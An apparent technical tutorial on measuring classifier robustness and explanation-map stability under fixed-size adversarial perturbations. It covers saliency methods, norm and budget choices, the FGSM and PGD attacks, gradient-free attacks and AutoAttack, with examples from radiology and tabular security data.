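# Testing Classifier Accuracy and Explanation Stability with Adversarial Perturbations of Fixed Size

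## What is being tested: predictions, explanations and small changes to the input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers run alongside an explanation method, which scores each part of the input by how much it affected the prediction. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the most harmful change to the input within a stated size limit, then records how it affects the predicted class and the explanation. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so high accuracy under attack is weak evidence that the explanations will remain stable.

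In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained neural networks to detect five findings in chest radiographs, including atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung. For one radiograph, a network put the probability of atelectasis at 58.1%. The researchers then altered the pixels so slightly that the radiograph looked the same, aiming to keep the probability unchanged while moving the area highlighted by the explanation to the top right corner of the image. This worked against all seven explanation methods they tried.

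Two radiologists practised on 150 labelled pairs of images, then tried to identify the altered image in each of 270 pairs from this experiment and a companion one. One was right 44.8% of the time and the other 23.3%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the first result is consistent with a radiologist who could not see the difference. The second is too low to be explained by guessing. That radiologist may have noticed a difference but mistaken the original image for the altered one, or may have left some pairs unanswered.

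### Scores, gradients and explanation maps

An image reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For every class c the classifier computes a score S_c(x), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score:

class(x) = argmax_c S_c(x)

A last step usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Explanation methods mostly work on the raw scores, since a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall.

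The gradient of S_c at x is the list of its partial derivatives, one per entry of x. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that entry changed slightly and the rest stayed fixed. An explanation map gives each pixel or other input feature an importance score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Other names for roughly the same thing are "saliency map", "sensitivity map", "attribution map" and "heat map".

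The predicted class depends only on which score is highest, so it stays the same until the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, reaches zero. Most explanation maps depend on how the scores change around x, which can shift a great deal while the margin remains large.

### How the common explanation methods work

The input gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel (the largest across the colour channels), and computing it takes one backward pass.

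Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their method, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say), walks in a straight line from x′ to x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

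IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the classifier's output for the class in question. The importance scores sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), so in the example x gets the full score of 1.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) designed *SmoothGrad* to reduce a different defect, the speckled look of gradient maps. They added random noise to many copies of an image, computed a map for each copy and averaged the maps. They found little visible improvement beyond about 50 copies.

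Grad-CAM loses fine detail because it uses the last convolutional layer of a network, where each "feature map" is a coarse grid recording where some learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weighted each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, summed the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. For some standard networks, the result is a 14 × 14 heat map, which software then stretches over the image.

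LIME explains a classifier's prediction without using gradients. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) greyed out random patches of an image and recorded the classifier's output for each altered version. They fitted a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The model's coefficients, one per patch, are the explanation.

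SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Features not yet added are set to reference values. Computing the exact value takes 2^d evaluations for d features (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), so the common version, KernelSHAP, samples subsets of features and fits a weighted linear regression instead.

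These methods measure somewhat different things, and their maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A stability test only compares one method's map before the perturbation with the same method's map after it, so it can't show which method is right. A method that ignored the classifier could get a perfect score. This is a practical concern, because guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, produces much the same map after an experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

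### The form the two tests share

Both tests solve the same kind of problem:

maximise H(x, x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation δ is the change added to the input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of this change, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. The pixel values of x + δ must also stay within their valid range. H is the harm caused by the perturbation.

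In a prediction attack, H is the classification loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct class. The test measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under the attack. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right with no perturbation.

In an explanation attack, H is the distance between the explanation maps of x and x + δ, and the search must also satisfy class(x + δ) = class(x). Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) stated the problem in this form in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The result is explanation stability, the similarity of the two maps under a stated measure. The class must stay the same because a map explains the predicted class. If the class changed, the new map would explain a different prediction and should not be expected to match the old one.

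In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran the explanation attack on skin, retina and chest images with a budget of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. In their example of a benign skin lesion, the input-gradient map changes drastically but the SmoothGrad map barely changes. Stability therefore depends on both the classifier and the explanation method, and a result for one method does not carry over to another.

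### Why search for the worst case

Adding random noise is close to useless for finding weaknesses in a classifier's predictions, though it would take much less computation than searching for an adversarial perturbation.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial attacks with random perturbations. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that a small attack could change the predicted class of about 90% of the test images. They then gave each of these vulnerable images 2,000 random perturbations, up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack on it. The prediction changed at least once for only 0.17% of these images. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, an attack could change one standard network's prediction for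 94.2% of the images, and random perturbations up to ten times as long changed it for 2.5% of those.

Geometry explains most of this. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near x. Only movement straight towards the boundary helps an attacker, and in n dimensions a random step of length r typically moves only about r/√n in that direction. An ImageNet picture in this experiment has 150,528 numbers, so √n is about 388, and a random step ten times as long as the attack covers roughly a fortieth of the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of a random step crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

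If the boundary were flat, though, noise ten times as long as the attack should almost never flip a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, even in 2,000 tries. In the experiment, it flipped about 41% of the vulnerable images. Either the real boundaries bend towards the data or the attack did not find the smallest change that flips the image. Even at this much larger size, noise still finds far fewer failures than a search does.

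Explanation maps are less robust to noise than predictions are. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from an image to a noisy copy that looked the same to a person, and tracked the derivative for a single pixel. The derivative fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. This result covers only one pixel in one image, but it suggests that gradient maps change somewhat even without an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran a baseline in which they shifted every pixel up or down by ε at random. If an explanation attack changes the map no more than this baseline does, it shows little beyond sensitivity to random noise.

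### From attacks on labels to attacks on explanations

Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced such images with a single gradient step, and stronger attacks that take many steps followed. For some years, attacks targeted only the predicted label. The 2016 Grad-CAM paper listed as one of its method's merits that its visualisations "are robust to adversarial images", but nobody had yet published an attack on the visualisations themselves.

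Ghorbani and colleagues published the first attack on explanation maps in 2017. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a map resemble a picture of the attacker's choice. Zhang and colleagues later disrupted seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on radiographs. Sarpong and Commey treat the manipulation of explanation maps as well documented.

People who act on the explanation need the second test. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses the explanation map of a malignant tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. An auditor may rely on explanations even more, because they can expose faults that accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing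 to do with either topic. Anyone able to manipulate the explanation could have hidden that flaw. A security analyst could not detect such an attack by monitoring for changed labels, because the labels stay the same.

Explanations can also change without an attacker. When Repetto and colleagues reduced the contrast of skin images, accuracy barely changed, but the explanation maps changed considerably for some combinations of network and explanation method.

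### Two failures to tell apart

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes two ways a perturbation can change an explanation. It can make the classifier give a wrong answer and change the explanation as well, or it can change the explanation but not the answer.

In *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), the explanation maps for clean tissue images emphasised tumour cells and other informative regions. After a prediction attack flipped the label, the maps looked clearly different. Counting that change as an explanation failure would record the same fault twice, so a tester should check the label first and measure explanation stability only on inputs whose label does not change.

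A perturbation can change the prediction and leave the explanation map almost unchanged, so a radiologist who checked the map for signs of trouble would find none. Zhang and colleagues also searched for perturbations of this kind. On one radiograph, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the maps stayed close to the originals. The effect was smaller on a commercial prototype whose internals they could not inspect. Images built to fool their own networks cut the prototype's diagnostic performance by 8.6%, with only minor changes to its maps.

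The radiograph at the start of this section shows the other failure, in which the label stays the same but the explanation changes. The cause is less obvious here. The network may have switched to different pixels to reach the same answer, in which case the new map is accurate. Or it may still rely on much the same pixels, and the map changed because a gradient is a poor summary of what the network uses. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in gradient maps reflects how networks classify or something more superficial, and measuring stability cannot settle the question. The cause makes little difference to the doctor planning a biopsy, who in either case would put the needle in different places for two images that look identical.

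## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation

Readers can conclude little from an accuracy of 60% under attack, or from a finding that explanations stayed stable, unless the tester also states how large the perturbations could be and which norm measured them. If the attacks on the predictions and on the explanations use different norms or size limits, readers can't tell which of the two changes first as the perturbations grow.

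### What each norm permits

Let δ_i be the change to the i-th of an input's n values. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the usual definitions:

- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, the largest single change
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²), the Euclidean length
- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δ_i|, the total amount of change
- ℓ0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δ_i ≠ 0 (strictly speaking not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same)

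An ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by up to ε. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it for their explanation attacks because it tightly controls how much any single feature can change. An ℓ2 budget allows either a tiny change everywhere or a bigger one in a few places. Under ℓ1, the same total change uses the same amount of the budget whether it is concentrated in a few values or spread across many. An ℓ0 budget limits only how many values change, so a handful of pixels may go from black to white.

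The differences are easiest to see with a linear score, w·x. Ignoring the limits of the valid range, the most an attacker can change it is ε Σ|w_i| under ℓ∞, ε √(Σ w_i²) under ℓ2 and ε max|w_i| under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every input value by ε, so every weight adds to the effect, even thousands of tiny ones, whereas under ℓ1 the attacker does best by changing only the input value with the largest |w_i|.

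A model that resists perturbations in one norm may have little resistance to those in another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 robust image classifiers under all four norms. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 66.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 9.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. Another, trained against ℓ1 attacks, kept 35.5% accuracy at the same ℓ∞ budget and 52.0% at the same ℓ1 budget. The choice of norm therefore has to depend on the task. For example, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest looking more closely at ℓ0 when the features are binary.

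### Converting between norms and scales

For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞

and the right-hand side is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 8/255 on a 0–1 scale, the ℓ2 length is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same change has a length of about 1.74. So one ℓ∞ budget allows seven times the ℓ2 length on the larger image, although no single pixel value changes more.

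These conversions also show when one result implies another. A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 also withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. But the customary ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and robustness at that budget neither implies nor follows from robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255, because the ℓ∞ budget allows ℓ2 lengths up to 1.74, while the ℓ2 budget lets a single value change by half its range. An ℓ2 length of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 2.3/255.

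It is easy to apply the perturbation budget on the wrong input scale. Many networks receive standardised pixels, which the software computes by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For ImageNet that standard deviation is about 0.23 on the 0–1 scale, so a pixel budget of 4/255 becomes about 0.07 in standardised units. A tester who applies 4/255 directly to the standardised values gives the attack less than a quarter of the intended budget.

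### Budgets in published work

Most studies copy their perturbation budgets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its four tracks: ℓ∞ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 4/255 for ImageNet, and ℓ2 at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. RobustBench has no ℓ2 track for ImageNet, where Scionis and colleagues use 3.0. The RobustBench budgets are still current. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests its ImageNet models at 4/255.

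Perturbation sizes vary much more across studies of explanations. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained models against perturbations of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used 1/255 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), which tests predictions on medical images, starts with perturbations of 0.021. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked classifiers of phishing pages and network traffic with perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

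Multiplying the share of the brightness range by 255 puts image budgets on one scale. For instance, a budget of 2.5% of the range is 6.4 brightness steps. All the budgets in the table are ℓ∞.

| Source | Data | Budget as stated | Share of range | Steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhusal and colleagues | ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Repetto and colleagues | Skin, retina and chest images | 2/255 | 0.8% | 2 |
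| RobustBench, as listed by Bunzel | ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.6% | 4 |
| *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* | Medical images | 0.021 (smallest) | 2.1% | 5.4 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ImageNet | 8 on a 0–255 scale | 3.1% | 8 |
| RobustBench, as listed by Bunzel | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3.1% | 8 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 10% | 25.5 |
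| Rajhans and Khawarev | Security tables | 0.3 standard deviations | Differs by feature | No equivalent |

The image budgets differ by up to a factor of 25, so two studies can disagree about whether explanations are stable and both be right. The last row has no single equivalent because a standard deviation covers a different share of each feature's range. On ImageNet pixels, 0.3 standard deviations would be about 17/255, roughly four times the benchmark budget.

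### At most ε, exactly ε, or the smallest change that works

Most attacks search over all perturbations of size at most ε. In principle, a larger ε can never raise the classifier's accuracy, since every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. In practice, measured accuracy sometimes rises anyway. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on networks that read marks on ballots, and one network's accuracy was zero at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. The perturbations that worked at 64/255 were still allowed at 255/255, so the true accuracy there is also zero and the attack failed to find them. Carlini and colleagues treat any such rise as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

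Other designs, such as the random baseline of Ghorbani and colleagues, use perturbations of exactly ε. The one-step attack that Rajhans and Khawarev use also changes every feature by ε, in the direction that should raise the loss according to the gradient. A test of this kind can miss a failure that occurs at a smaller size. The full size is useful for a baseline, though, because a random shift of ±ε on every pixel has the greatest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ budget allows. If an explanation attack changes the map more than the baseline does, the reason can't be that the attack's perturbation is longer.

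The remaining design has no budget at all. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y

where y is the correct class and x + δ must stay in the valid range. *AttackBench* (2024) calls these minimum-norm attacks and notes that the problem is harder, because the attacker has to find an error and also shrink the perturbation. Some attacks that see only the predicted label work this way by construction. As *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes them, they start from a misclassified input and gradually move it towards the original.

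The result is a distance d(x) for each input, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier was wrong to begin with. One run then gives robust accuracy at every budget:

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

The search may miss the closest error, so d(x) can be too large and the resulting accuracy too high. A tester using a fixed-budget attack has to repeat it for each budget or, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, run a binary search on the budget for each input.

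For an explanation attack, the tester must also decide in advance how much change counts as success, because an explanation map changes by degrees rather than flipping as a prediction does. For example, the tester could look for the smallest perturbation that pushes five of the ten highest-scoring features out of the top ten without changing the class.

### What a single budget hides

Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models whose curves of accuracy against ℓ2 budget cross. At the benchmark budget of 0.5, the first model kept 71.1% accuracy and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets the second model was more accurate, and the area under its whole curve was slightly larger. Across the ℓ2 budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞ they observed only one pair of models that changed order beyond the benchmark budget, although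 all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places over the full range.

A curve of accuracy against attack budget can have many points and still miss the range where much of the loss occurs. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% with no attack to 62.0% at the smallest of 14 budgets and 34.7% at the largest, so half of the total loss had occurred by the first budget tested. Accuracy was slightly higher at the next budget, at 64.0%, a difference of three images out of 150. This is possible because the attack took a single step of fixed size instead of searching everything within the budget.

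Testers of explanations have particular reason to include very small budgets, since a map can change under perturbations much smaller than those needed to change the label. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) measured explanations for classifiers that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices, at budgets of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.020. Agreement on the five most important features fell with each increase in budget, while cosine similarity, which compares the overall direction of two maps, fell only moderately. A test with one budget and one measure would have missed both the trend and the difference between the measures.

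The curve of accuracy against perturbation size should extend to perturbations large enough to bring accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess at that size. If the measured accuracy there is above chance, the attack is not working properly.

Some authors condense the curve into an average. Rajhans and Khawarev, for example, average accuracy over ten budgets from 0 to 0.3, and warn that the result is comparable only with averages over the same range. An average also hides the shape of the curve, because a sharp early drop followed by a plateau can have the same average as a slow, steady decline.

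### A small norm does not guarantee an invisible change

Norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is, although researchers often justify a small budget by saying that people can't see the change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of slightly rotating or shifting an image. People barely notice the difference, but the ℓp distance is large because pixels near edges take on quite different values.

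*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people's judgements directly and found that no pixel norm, for any p from 0 to infinity, fits them. The closest was p = 3, which is rarely used. Alternatives such as the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, did not fit either. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also tested human viewers and rejected the norms, but saw more promise in image-quality metrics as a substitute.

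Attacks can also fool metrics built on neural networks. LPIPS, a popular one, compares two images by the activations they produce inside a network. The German institute appliedAI attacked the classifier VGG-16 and found that the attack distorted LPIPS scores computed with the same network. When LPIPS used a different network, ordinary ℓ∞ attacks hardly affected the scores, but attacks that limit how far brightness moves across the image still distorted them. The institute concluded that surveys of people are still necessary.

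A small survey is practical; the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, used two radiologists. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, ran a pilot experiment and then chose an ℓ2 budget of 5, below the level at which their viewers detected noise. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that budget is about 3.3/255 per value. For ballot images, *Busting the Paper Ballot* judged changes up to 8/255 imperceptible on screen and 16/255 noticeable. Neither threshold carries over to radiographs, which have different textures and are read by experts.

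Some attackers also don't care whether their changes are visible. A malicious program has to keep working and evade the detector, but no one looks at its bytes. Carlini and colleagues still defend norm-based tests as a minimum, because a classifier that fails on perturbations with a small norm will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, although one that passes may fail too.

### Tabular data and the yes/no feature

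For images, the tester only has to clip each value to its valid range, but tables have more rules. *FraudBench* (2026) lists some for financial records: transaction amounts must be positive, category codes must be valid, and loan fields may have to satisfy arithmetic relations. An attack that ignores such rules can produce invalid data. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical feature whose columns should hold only 0 or 1.

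Categorical features are awkward to handle with any norm. The usual encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere. Changing the category, for example from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0], always has an ℓ2 length of √2, or about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) observes that this is a large fixed change, while an attacker can change numerical features by as little as they like.

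A yes/no feature scaled to unit variance shows the problem exactly. Suppose a share p of the records have the value 1 and the rest have 0. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so after scaling the two values are

1 / √(p(1 − p))

apart. This gap is smallest when p = 0.5, where it equals 2. For p = 0.1 it is 3.3, and for p = 0.01 about 10. Flipping the feature therefore costs at least 2 standard deviations, and a budget of 0.3 can't pay for it. With p = 0.5, the most the attacker can do is move a "no" from 0 to 0.15 on the original scale. Every non-zero perturbation within the budget produces a value that no real record has.

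Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing data is an example. They describe its 48 features as binary or ternary, although they also mention some that take a wide range of values. A ternary feature with equally spaced values has the same problem, since neighbouring values are at least 1 standard deviation apart. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that none of their attacks enforces validity. Their test shows how the classifiers behave between valid values, and a failure there may be mathematically real. But a phishing page's link either contains an IP address or doesn't, so an attacker can't change that feature by 0.15, and the test doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the failure.

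*CaFA* (2025) takes a more realistic approach. It scales each feature by its range, limits both the largest scaled change and the number of features changed, and keeps category codes valid. It also mines the data for rules about how features relate to each other. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that a solver then checks each perturbed record against these rules, and the attack adjusts any record that breaks them. With range scaling, however, one extreme value stretches a feature's range and so loosens the budget for every other record.

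If all the features are yes/no, the tester can replace the continuous budget with a limit of k flips. With 48 features, there are 1,176 ways to flip one or two of them, and 18,472 ways to flip up to three. A computer can try them all, discard any that break a rule, and record the worst prediction and the largest change in the explanation. For budgets this small, this finds the true worst case, which a weak attack could miss.

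## Attacking the prediction and checking that the attack is strong enough

A tester can try every permitted perturbation when the input is a handful of yes/no features, but not when it is an image. Even if each value in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise by 8/255, fall by 8/255 or stay the same, the number of possible perturbations would have 1,466 digits. Testers therefore search for a harmful perturbation, and a search can miss one that exists. Any failure it finds is real, provided the perturbation stays within the budget. The measured robust accuracy on the tested inputs can therefore never be too low, but a weak attack can make it much too high.

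### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack comes from working out the worst perturbation for a linear classifier. Take two classes and let w·x + b be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, which is the sum of the terms w_i δ_i. To lower the margin as much as an ℓ∞ budget allows, the attacker sets δ_i to −ε where w_i is positive and to +ε where it is negative:

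δ = −ε sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε Σ|w_i|

Suppose 100 weights each have size 0.1 and the margin is 0.5. The weights' sizes add up to 10, so the attack lowers the margin by 10ε, and the prediction flips when ε exceeds 0.05.

Random noise of the same size changes the margin far less than the attack does. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, each one changes the margin by 0.005, and most of these changes cancel. The typical total is ε √(Σ w_i²) = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, a tenth of the margin. The noise would match the attack only if all 100 random signs matched the attack's, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

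The gap between the effects of the attack and random noise widens as the number of features grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n weights of average size m, the attack changes the score by εmn, which is proportional to n. The effect of random noise grows only with √n. Increasing the number of weights from 100 to 10,000, each of size 0.1, multiplies the attack's effect by 100 and the noise's effect by 10.

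A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the classification loss J instead:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the correct class. The sign is now positive because the attacker wants to raise the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it takes one backward pass through the network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

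FGSM is only an approximation on a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose the loss rises until a feature has increased by 0.1 and then falls again. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM increases the feature by the full 0.3 in one step, and the loss there may be lower than it was at the start.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this from the original input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that became the standard test, projected gradient descent or PGD. It works as follows:

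1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α. Under ℓ∞, add α sign(g) to δ. Under ℓ2, add α g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ back into the budget. Under ℓ∞, clip each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. Under ℓ2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has taken T steps.
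7. Run the whole search again from other random starts, and count the input as robust only if the classifier gets it right every time.

The two step rules differ because the most harmful direction depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, as in the linear example, and under ℓ2 it is the gradient scaled to the right length.

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists two differences between PGD and BIM. PGD starts at a random point, and it uses projection instead of clipping. Under ℓ∞, projection is the same as clipping, so the two attacks differ only in the random start. In the software library *Torchattacks* (2020), PGD draws each entry of the starting perturbation uniformly from −ε to ε.

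Random starts matter because a search that climbs the loss can get stuck on a minor peak. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), Mądry and colleagues ran many searches from random points near real inputs and ended up at similar peaks. They argued from this that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be using only gradients. Their evidence is about the networks they tried, but a tester with a different network can compare restarts to check whether they also reach similar peaks.

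In T steps of size α, an attack can move each feature by at most Tα, so it cannot use its full budget ε if Tα is smaller than ε. With a random start, Tα should be at least 2ε, because a feature that starts at −ε may need to reach +ε. It is sensible to set Tα somewhat above these minimums, because a feature reverses direction whenever its gradient changes sign.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), some standard step sizes caused this problem by leaving the perturbations well short of the limit, so the effective budget was much smaller than the stated one. To fix this, the paper treats the search as a random walk, which covers a distance of about α√T in T steps of size α. It therefore sets α = ε/√T under ℓ2, which is about 0.22ε for 20 steps.

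Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a similar step of 0.25ε under ℓ∞, also with 20 steps, so the search could travel five times the budget. Durgule ran the attack from three random starts per image and kept the worst result. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with ordinary training and 91.6% clean accuracy misclassified all 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.1. The average loss stopped rising before the last step, which suggests that 20 steps were enough here. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps before the estimate of robustness is accurate.

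### Attacks that do not use gradients

PGD needs the model's gradient, but a tester of a commercial product may see only its outputs, and some models have no useful gradient. In these cases, the tester can use one of two kinds of attack, depending on whether they can see the model's scores or only the predicted label.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, uses scores to estimate the gradient. It moves one feature j by a small amount h and measures how much the loss L changes:

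g_j ≈ (L(x + h e_j) − L(x)) / h

where e_j stands for a change in feature j alone. A full estimate for d features takes d + 1 evaluations, which is 49 for phishing data with 48 features and 150,529 for an ImageNet picture.

Square Attack also uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes a random square patch of the image, evaluates the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss went up.

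HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's predicted label. Like other label-only attacks, it starts from a misclassified input and moves it towards the original. It first uses binary search to find a point between the two inputs that lies on the decision boundary. It then checks which side random nearby points fall on to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, moves along that direction, and repeats.

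### AutoAttack and current benchmark figures

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if the classifier withstands them all. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, which can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and the gradient to 0. The second therefore uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack.

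Taking the worst result for each input can give a much lower accuracy than any single attack does. Suppose one attack fools inputs 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools inputs 31 to 60. Separately they give accuracies of 60% and 70%, but the classifier withstands both attacks on only 40 inputs. Testers can also take the worst result over attacks they choose themselves, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does with FGSM, two lengths of PGD and a fourth attack, alongside AutoAttack.

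AutoAttack adds more to plain PGD on some networks than on others. One CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. On the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, which suggests that the gradients were a reliable guide. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it posed no threat to the models under test.

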